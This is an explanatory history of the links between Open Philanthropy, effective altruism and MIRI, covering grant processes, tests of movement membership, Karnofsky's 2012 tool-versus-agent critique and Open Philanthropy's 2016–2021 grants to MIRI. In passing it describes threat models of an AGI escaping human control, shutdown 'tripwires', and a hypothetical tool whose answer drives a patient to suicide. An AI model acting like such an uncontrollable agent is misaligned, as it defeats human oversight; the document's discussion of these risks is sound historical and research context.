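# Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement and MIRI: shared money, divided views and disputes over membership

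## The three bodies, how the money moves and what membership can mean

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American grantmaker and the largest charitable funder of AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest organisation devoted to the danger that AI much more capable than people could threaten human survival. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and to act on the answer. The three have overlapped for years. MIRI has received grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and Open Philanthropy has drawn staff and ideas from effective altruism. They have also disagreed about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, and by 2026 people close to all three were arguing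 in public about who belonged to which group.

Part of the trouble is that the three are different kinds of thing. MIRI and Open Philanthropy have boards, payrolls and bank accounts, while effective altruism has none of these and keeps no membership roll. The sociologist Mario Diani (1992) compared leading scholars' definitions in *The concept of social movement* and concluded that a movement is a network of informal ties between people, groups and organisations that share an identity and take one side in a conflict. Because an organisation can only be part of such a network, nobody can publish an official position on AI for effective altruism, as MIRI can for itself.

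### MIRI, Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

MIRI is a US 501(c)(3) charity based in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem, now called alignment. It took its present name in 2013. Today it does research and public outreach, and it wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment. Yudkowsky is still its best-known figure, and Nate Soares has been its president since June 2023, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. MIRI is much smaller than its former funder, Open Philanthropy, and ran on about $2 million a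 year when Open Philanthropy examined it in 2016.

Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Holden Karnofsky was executive director in the early years, and Alexander Berger is chief executive now. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* puts the grants it has directed since 2014 at over $7 billion, across AI, global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and other causes. Its legal structure is unusual for an organization of that size, because most of the staff work for two entities that make no grants. One is a limited liability company whose employees investigate and recommend grants, and the other is a nonprofit for research (Coefficient Giving, *Our Structure*).

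Good Ventures, by contrast, has a great deal of money but says it employs no full-time staff and relies on its two advisers, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million in areas of its own choosing. Good Ventures is Tuna's foundation, and she also chairs Open Philanthropy's board, on which Moskovitz sits.

The usual definition of effective altruism comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* reproduces his 2019 wording, which defines it as the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and the use of those findings to try to improve the world. "The good" tentatively means everyone's welfare, counted impartially. The first part of the definition describes a field of research, and the second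 describes a practical project, or social movement. Other prominent names include the philosophers Peter Singer and Toby Ord.

How many people this comes to depends on what one counts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*, published in February 2026, sorts the people who used the Centre's programmes in 2025 by how deeply they engaged:

| Level of engagement | People in 2025 | An action that counts |
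|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 58,000 | Viewing three or more pages of the movement's main website |
| Engaging repeatedly | 10,000 | Completing an online course |
| Starting to act on EA principles | 4,900 | Attending an EA Global conference |
| Contributing substantially | about 2,700 | Holding a recognisably high-impact job after using the Centre's programmes |

Each of the first three rows includes everyone who qualified for a higher level. The top row will also include people who read three pages and disliked them. An older estimate, in Rethink Priorities' *How many people are there in the EA community*, started from 926 highly engaged people who had answered the 2019 survey of the movement and scaled up to account for those who had not. The forum thread *What is the size of the EA community?* gives the result as about 2,315 highly engaged people and 6,500 active ones (range 4,700 to 10,000).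 The two methods measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether the movement grew between 2019 and 2025. Both put the committed core at a few thousand people, few enough for many of them to know one another.

### The surrounding institutions

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and its main online forum, supports local groups, and makes grants through EA Funds. 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a working life, gives career advice and keeps a job board. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, led by Nick Bostrom, studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford and first led by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, worked on how to rank the world's problems.

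LessWrong is an online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning. It is the home of the rationalist community, which overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct from it. Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, runs the site. Two sources of money matter besides Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a grant process that distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, makes mostly small grants to people and projects concerned with humanity's long-run prospects.

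OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021.

### The route of a grant

A grant from Coefficient Giving usually passes through five stages, which Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out.

1. **Strong interest.** A member of staff, the investigator, finds a possible grantee, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Most grantees do not apply; the investigator goes to them.
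2. **Investigation.** Over one to three months the investigator asks what the money would do, what could go wrong and how the plan would change with more or less of it. This costs the grantee around 20 hours. An earlier description by Open Philanthropy put it at 2 to 10.
3. **Conditional approval.** The investigator makes the case in writing, and senior staff accept or reject it, often within two weeks.
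4. **Formal approval.** The company recommends the grant to whichever body will pay. That may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or a grantmaking charity within Coefficient Giving itself. The payer does its own legal checks and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a university abroad.
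5. **Evaluation.** By default the grantee owes no formal written report. The investigator gets in touch, commonly every six months, to ask how the work is going, and a renewal means another investigation.

Grants are in effect decided at the third stage, conditional approval. Over 99.5 per cent of the grants that passed it were later paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone.

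Even at the third stage, "Open Philanthropy" may mean one person. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner wrote that the organisation tried to rely on the judgement of the programme officer who knew the field. A note added in March 2017 made this a rule. Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 per cent, it was enough that they could imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10 per cent at their own discretion, subject to some basic checks. A grant under that rule was therefore stronger evidence that somebody competent at Open Philanthropy thought well of the project than that the leadership did.

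From mid-2015, most of the money came from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the adviser recommends grants and the charity has the final legal say. Toner also explained that Open Philanthropy would still write that it had "made a grant" when the fund paid on its recommendation. This wording did little harm as long as adviser and payer agreed about nearly everything. People in the field took a grant or a refusal as a sign of whether Open Philanthropy's staff thought well of a project.

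That reading was no longer safe after June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default enter no new causes in the near term. Berger, writing for Open Philanthropy, gave the example that his staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. (Good Ventures reopened that subject, and some others, in October 2025.) So when someone reported in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy did not fund a project, the staff might have judged it weak, or they might have liked it but had no donor willing to fund it. We can't tell which from the 99.5 per cent figure, because it leaves out every project that staff never wrote up because they lacked a donor.

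Many outsiders made the opposite mistake and continued to treat Open Philanthropy, the adviser, and Good Ventures, the foundation, as one body. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gave this as one of the reasons for the name change. By then, Open Philanthropy could recommend a project that Good Ventures did not want and find someone else to pay. Outside donors gave more than $300 million on its advice over about two years, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported when the name changed, though mostly for global health. Berger had described the dependence on a single funder as especially high for work on catastrophic risks, including AI.

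### Four tests of membership

Without a membership list, people who say that somebody "is EA" must rely on some other sign. The four common signs are money, people, self-description and shared beliefs. These often conflict, and many disputes about membership arise because the two sides use different ones.

An organisation passes the **money** test if the group's funders pay for it, or if it pays for the group. Funding records make this the easiest test to check, but funding concentration, the share of income that comes from the largest funder, is more informative than a yes or no. An institute that gets 5 per cent of its budget from one foundation can risk annoying it, but one that gets 80 per cent probably can't. Funding is also weak evidence of loyalty. Diani distinguishes movements from coalitions, in which the parties work together because it suits each of them and may never form a common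 identity. A funder and a grantee can have the same kind of arrangement.

One way to judge membership is by personal ties, meaning jobs, board seats, friendships, marriages and shared houses. These are the informal ties in Diani's definition, and people share ideas and job offers through them. The test is weak because nearly everyone in a small field has a tie to nearly everyone else. A former colleague on the board may be an ally, or the two may have parted after a row.

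**Self-description** is whether the person or organisation claims to belong. This criterion respects people's own account of themselves, but they can abuse it by claiming the label when it brings in grants and dropping it when it brings bad press. Some people decline the label out of modesty, because calling oneself an effective altruist can sound like calling oneself a good person. Diani would also require that others, both inside and outside the movement, see the person as part of it. It is better to treat that condition separately, because an opponent can apply the label to someone who has never accepted it.

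**Shared beliefs.** This test seems the most fundamental but is the hardest to apply, because people in the movement disagree about whether it has a creed. Toner argued in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* that effective altruism is honestly asking how to do the most good, so it doesn't matter who "counts" as an effective altruist. James Fodor replied in *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question* that the movement does have shared commitments. Fodor describes the movement more accurately, since MacAskill's definition already includes the claims that welfare is what matters and that it matters impartially, which plenty of thoughtful people reject. But as Diani stresses, people in a movement can share an identity without holding uniform opinions, so disagreeing about AI does not by itself put anyone outside it.

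Donors' motives make the test even harder to apply. The philosopher Amy Berg, in *Effective Altruism*, imagines a donor called Anne who gives to reproductive health charities because of her own life experience, not because she has concluded that this does the most good overall. Her money still helps people in great need. Whether she shares the movement's beliefs depends on whether one looks at where her money goes or why she gives it.

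An invented case shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose the Larkfield Institute, a nonprofit with twelve staff, checks whether chatbots can help criminals break into hospital computers. Of its $3 million budget, $2.1 million comes from a foundation whose founders call themselves effective altruists. Larkfield passes the money test, with a funding concentration of 70 per cent. The evidence on the people test is weak, since two junior staff found their jobs through 80,000 Hours but nobody on the board has any tie to the movement. The director, a former hospital engineer, says when asked that she is not an effective altruist. She chose the work because she once watched a ward lose its records, and she has never compared its value with that of buying malaria nets. A newspaper could truthfully report that effective altruists provide most of Larkfield's money, but the director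 would have good grounds to complain if it called Larkfield an effective altruist organisation.

Now suppose that the grant ends and a group of hospitals funds the whole budget. A new director arrives who spent five years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and picks projects by estimating lives saved per dollar. Larkfield now fails the money test but does much better on the tests of people and beliefs, though it does the same work in the same office. The self-description test gives a mixed result, because the director calls herself an effective altruist but keeps the label off the institute's website, where the hospitals might not like it.

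## From the Singularity Institute to an EA funder's interest in AI, 2000 to 2015

The Singularity Institute came out of a small online scene whose members wanted smarter-than-human AI soon. They argued on mailing lists such as SL4, which began in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. That May, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for a futurists' gathering. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's founding to 27 July. The institute, now called MIRI, is therefore older than both GiveWell, which started in 2007, and the name "effective altruism", which came from a vote in December 2011.

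### Early aims and early money

By 2001 Yudkowsky was writing at length about how to give an AI the right goals. He called an AI whose goals suit human values "Friendly". When the institute shifted its focus from building AI quickly to building it safely, it still planned to build the AI itself. In a talk posted online in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to make a Friendly AI, after which he would "go and actually build one". Karnofsky later recalled that the staff seemed to think they might do this long before any other group.

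The institute did all this on a small budget, which was $541,080 in 2009. Its best-known donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, whom the founders of the AI company DeepMind got to know through the institute's circle. Jaan Tallinn later became a major donor, and readers of Yudkowsky's essays sent smaller sums. The donors did not all want the same thing. Karnofsky watched Thiel speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute helped to run, and got the impression that Thiel favoured faster innovation in general. That position is hard to reconcile with the view that advanced AI will be a catastrophe by default. According to a commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, some of the institute's money had paid for Ben Goertzel's research on building general AI.

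### Karnofsky's early doubts

Karnofsky met people from this circle in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, and Carl Shulman, a researcher, made the case to him for worrying about AI. He granted that very powerful AI was possible in principle and that nobody could assume it would be friendly. He explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he held back because the case lacked support from people with relevant expertise. He guessed that they had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to engage.

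By 2010 GiveWell's followers were asking about the institute. Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. The comments turned to an argument he often heard from the institute's supporters, that even a minute chance of success justifies a donation when human survival is at stake. Karnofsky thought this was a case of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle named in Yudkowsky's circle. In the puzzle, a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make paying look like a good bet.

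The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI six years later, compared such donations with voting. One vote in some American swing states has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting a mugging. He argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point matters more than an election, so a 1 in 10 million chance of doing that should be worth paying for. That chance is equivalent to an expected cut in the risk of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹), and Beckstead thought a lifetime of good donations could achieve at least that. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and few work on preventing extinction.

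Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted them, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no estimate he could trust of the institute's chance of success, and he suspected that he put it above zero only because his brain could not produce a low enough probability.

Karnofsky (2011) still interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute in February 2011. They described projects including a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet. He understood them to mean that they had no real use for more money. The same year he had a long exchange with Tallinn, published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky tried out the idea that later became central to his critique.

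### The case against Friendly AI

Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong in May 2012. GiveWell endorsed the conclusion that it would not recommend the institute, but the arguments were his own. Beckstead, Cari Tuna and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, commented on a draft. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, also commented, and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

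Karnofsky first restated the institute's case. In his account, somebody may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. It will reshape the world to get the highest score, and people will not be able to stop it. Almost any such rule leaves out most of what people value, so somebody must work out a Friendly utility function before the first AGI arrives.

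Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AGI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the institute's argument that its design was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent once somebody switched the machine on. The formal definition of "safe" might not match what the programmers meant, their values might prove catastrophic in some way they had not foreseen, or the machine's model of the world might be wrong. An all-powerful AGI would allow no trial run to reveal such errors. He quoted a comparison by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure and still find mistakes in the proofs and in the definitions of security.

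Muehlhauser agreed with nearly all of this. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) he added other worries, for example that an AI's values might change for the worse as its understanding of the world changed. But he did not think any of this counted against the institute, because work on Friendly AI, however hard, could still lower the risk unless some safer kind of AI was available. That is a fair answer, and it means the dispute depends entirely on whether Karnofsky had found a safer kind.

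### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought he had, and his example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and shows the best one. It has no goal of getting the user to a destination. If you don't like the route, you can ignore it or change the settings.

Karnofsky said that an agent and a tool differ in their instructions. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool only displays the calculation. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, so he expected that they could build AGI as a tool and would do so by default. A tool would have no motive to deceive its users. It could help them work out how to build a safe agent, and would probably make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete.

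He had already heard three replies to this and answered each of them:

- **Self-improvement.** Many people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool.
- **Gathering data.** To score its options well, a program might need to go out and collect information. Karnofsky's tool would treat its data as fixed and tell the user what else would be worth collecting.
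- **The race for power.** Somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such people.

Yudkowsky wrote the institute's reply on this subject. His best point was that showing the user the result, the step that sounds most harmless, can be dangerous. If the chess computer Deep Blue were asked why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. A program therefore has to choose which explanation to give, and its designers must tell it what makes one explanation better than another. Rewarding accurate predictions can lead to failures like one a LessWrong commenter had imagined, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs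 and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require the same rare specialists as building a safe agent.

He also disputed that tools are the normal form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. A systems administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that at work he first writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act without his approval once its answers are reliable.

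Muehlhauser added a weaker argument of his own, that even if six careful teams build tools, the seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. That is true, but it repeats the argument about a race for power, and he did not explain why the seventh team would consult the institute's theory.

Karnofsky's main remaining objection was that the theory would probably prove irrelevant. He thought it mattered only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. If specialised programs transformed the world first, people would face the problem with far better knowledge and equipment than they had in 2012. He compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted a team of experts who could follow whatever kind of AI emerged, and that the danger did not depend on one program improving itself overnight. Hardware might advance faster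 than software, he argued, so that once someone found the right software, the world could go from one such AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy it.

Karnofsky thought the institute's theory would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would raise the risk of extinction, because the theory encouraged people to build agents. He suggested that donors who cared about extinction put their money into a donor-advised fund and wait for something better.

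### Criticism of the organisation

The second half of the critique was about competence. Karnofsky said he would normally have avoided such personal criticism, but the institute was asking donors to trust its people to do something nobody had done before.

| Karnofsky's criticism | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people endorsed the institute's specific views. | It had not tried very hard to get endorsements, though the leading AI textbook discussed its work. |
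| It avoided hard tests of its ability, such as making something people would buy. | Commercial work would distract from the mission, but tests were worth having where possible. |
| It believed, without good evidence, that its people were unusually rational. | They were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves. |
| Staff spent their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books instead of AI theory. | A research team needed a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, so the institute had to build a following first. |

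Karnofsky also brought up a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. The board had reported the theft, knowing that this would put donors off. Muehlhauser said in his reply that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books, and he invited anyone who was worried to donate for that purpose.

The institute conceded most of the argument about its organisation. When Muehlhauser took over, he phoned its advisers, and most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He recommended *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote of the years before Muehlhauser took over, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this." One commenter suggested that if the staff had ignored the standard books on running a charity, they might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with AI researchers. Yudkowsky's defence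 was that managing people and finding the right mathematical problems are different skills, and that he had only ever claimed to have the second.

### The two circles meet

While Karnofsky was arguing with the Singularity Institute, two Oxford organisations wanted to form a joint legal body and needed a name for it. They were 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), MacAskill recalled that people who tried to do as much good as possible were then jokingly calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders". The group voted for "Centre for Effective Altruism", expecting to use the name only in paperwork and not in public. He dated the vote to 5 December 2011, but in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) he gave the date as 3 December and the number of participants as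 seventeen.

The name took a while to spread. Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, still leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". The following February he added that people seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". Peter Singer then used the name in a TED talk in 2013, and the movement's conferences began the same year.

Yudkowsky's circle had come across the phrase earlier. In January 2003 somebody wrote a page called "EffectiveAltruism" for the SL4 wiki, arguing that money for work on the singularity would do more good than money for an AIDS charity. Yudkowsky wrote "effective altruist" once in 2007, though he doubts he deserves credit for the term. Interest in charity also grew on LessWrong, which held a contest in late 2010 for the best article on giving efficiently. Beckstead belonged to both circles. He voted on the Oxford name in 2011, and by 2012 he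 had helped Muehlhauser, Shulman and the researcher Paul Christiano outline a paper on the case for AI risk.

Two changes in 2013 brought Karnofsky and the institute closer. He moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked on AI and later shared a house with Beckstead. The institute became MIRI and made technical research its main work. Its new agenda, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical and included the problem of how a program should assign probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computing to check. Open Philanthropy lists a 2013 meeting at which Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt discussed strategy with MIRI. According to notes from a strategy conversation that October, Yudkowsky was to write up open problems in Friendly AI next, perhaps drafting them on Facebook, while Muehlhauser and two colleagues handled the administration.

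Karnofsky's staff began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014. Later that year Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on what might happen if machines became much cleverer than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found much the same message as MIRI's, put more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Friends in the field also told Karnofsky that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

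Karnofsky paused the investigation to wait for a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn, held in January 2015. The open letter that followed was too broad to count as support for Bostrom, and Karnofsky did not treat it as such. But reports from the conference persuaded him that experts had no strong unstated counterarguments. Most had never looked at the question. That removed a reason to dismiss the danger from AI, but it did not show that the danger was real.

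Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and Karnofsky briefly wondered whether his own involvement was still needed. His organisation decided to add money to the resulting grant programme. Muehlhauser left MIRI that year and went to work for Karnofsky at GiveWell.

### What Karnofsky took back and what he kept

In 2016 Karnofsky reviewed his old views in detail and withdrew the assumption behind his early doubts, which was that an important subject must have experts somewhere and that their silence means they disagree. He now thought that no academic field covered the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

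He also lost most of his faith in the distinction between tools and agents. None of the AI researchers he had seen respond to *Superintelligence* had used it, and two methods that were exciting the field gave him further reason for doubt. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, produces programs whose workings are very hard to inspect, so the clear display he had imagined might be impossible. He still thought tools had some potential.

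Karnofsky's views on Pascal's Mugging had been closer to those of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute than he had thought. Key staff at both organisations did not rely on tiny probabilities, and usually argued that the events they feared had at least a 1 or 10 per cent chance of happening. Karnofsky still believed in learning from feedback by trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting, and thought that much of the EA community still undervalued this. He also still rejected the claim that it is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations to give to GiveWell's top charities.

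He thought MIRI had become better run and had been right to raise the alarm, but he was still not persuaded by its solution. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, he and his colleagues still had strong reservations about the research.

### How the funder described itself

GiveWell accepted the new label early, declaring itself in 2013 "proud to be part of the nascent 'effective altruist' movement". Karnofsky was more careful in a 2015 post on the movement's forum about GiveWell Labs, the project that grew into Open Philanthropy. He wrote that he and his colleagues thought of GiveWell as an effective altruist organisation but knew that the term was "subject to multiple interpretations, not all of which apply to us", without listing the interpretations he was excluding.

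In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger bet on AI that year than on any other cause, though not necessarily in money. One reason he gave was that it was well connected in the effective altruism community, which included many of the people who knew most about the subject. That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote of himself, "I identify as part of this community", but described the community as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". He also objected to many of the ideas associated with the movement, and to some of its people and organisations.

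In the same year Open Philanthropy described MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and as particularly well aligned with its own values. This was reasonable given the shared concerns and personal ties. But the movement did not yet exist when people told Karnofsky about MIRI in 2007, and in 2016 he called those people "pre-effective-altruists".

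## Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2021

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to MIRI between August 2016 and February 2020, totalling $14,756,250. Its support rose from $500,000 in the first year to about $4.4 million a year in 2020 and 2021. Its published opinion of MIRI's research changed much less. It improved once, in 2017, after one favourable review.

| Awarded | Sum | Length | Stated reason |
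|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | MIRI's past contributions and possible future value, despite strong reservations about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive outside review of one result, and less worry that a large grant would look like an endorsement |
| June 2018 | $150,000 | Three to six months per person | Stipends for programmers moving into AI safety |
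| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the sum |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same |

The date of the first award comes from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. The 2019 sum includes $540,000 that Open Philanthropy added that November.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy explained the first grant at unusual length because its staff had found MIRI hard to assess and expected other donors to want a frank opinion. MIRI was outside academia, and its work often didn't fit into any academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

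For Nick Beckstead's investigation, MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, which would show what an extra hire might contribute. This also avoided a conflict of interest, because Paul Christiano, who was advising Open Philanthropy, may have worked on some of MIRI's older papers.

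Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, also read the papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and why it might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

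Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself did much better, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. Another paper, by Vadim Kosoy, got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' discussion by comparing all five results with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

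The advisers also doubted that the research would matter much even if it succeeded. They agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

These verdicts may deserve a little less weight because all four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda closer to ordinary machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work of that kind. They were probably among the best-qualified outsiders available, but they were not neutral about which approach deserved funding. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

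MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. The prediction was right, but weak work would probably have drawn bad reviews too. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the published reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable, but it defended two papers that reviewers had thought unimportant, saying they had led directly to logical induction.

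### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could make a case for any grant between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The top figure would have let MIRI hire as fast as it could and stop prioritizing fundraising. Staff chose $500,000 because they felt it would signal their attitude most accurately.

Open Philanthropy's staff supported MIRI mainly because they were unsure of their own negative assessment of its research. MIRI had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years when hardly anyone else did, and if its research was better than it looked, few other funders would pay for it. Staff also valued having some researchers who were pessimistic about standard approaches and looked for ways those approaches could fail. They hoped MIRI's newer work on machine learning would turn out better than the papers they had read.

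Part of the grant was for things MIRI had already done. The advisers and staff agreed that MIRI deserved support for its early writing on how to give AI the right values. It had also helped start two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. The grant was also partly for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's closeness to its own values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism", among its smaller reasons for funding MIRI. Elsewhere on the page, while explaining why MIRI was hard to evaluate, it said that it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and, in the next sentence, that MIRI was not part of mainstream academia. MIRI's staff reviewed the page before publication and the description stayed in, so they presumably didn't object to it very strongly.

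Besides its reservations about the mathematics, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risk, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. It expected to renew the grant once, but said it was unlikely to keep doing so for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

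### Agent foundations and an example

The research under review was part of MIRI's "agent foundations" agenda, specifically the part called highly reliable agent design. This work tries to describe how an ideal AI would reason and make decisions, in mathematics precise enough to show whether a real design falls short. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

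Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty. For example, a program might have to bet on whether a certain digit of pi, too far along for any computer to reach, is a 7. The digit is already determined mathematically, so a reasoner who saw every logical consequence of what it knew, as textbook probability theory assumes, would give the statement a probability of 0 or 1. A real program can't do that. A probability of one in ten seems sensible, but the textbook theory doesn't justify it. Nor does the theory explain how the program should revise its probability after computing for another hour, or how this probability should fit with those it gives thousands of related statements.

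"Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, treats such probabilities as market prices. A contract on a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved. Their method sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. If no fast strategy can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach ten cents for digits far enough along. The method is much too slow for practical use, but it gave the first precise answer to the question.

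MIRI did not expect anyone to build a safe AI by using this method directly. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that designers need theoretical knowledge of how to make agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations the programmers never imagined. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared a bad early choice in AI design to one made by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

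### Dewey's doubts

In 2017, Dewey said he agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes in the design of an advanced AI would be catastrophic. But he doubted that this research would prevent such mistakes.

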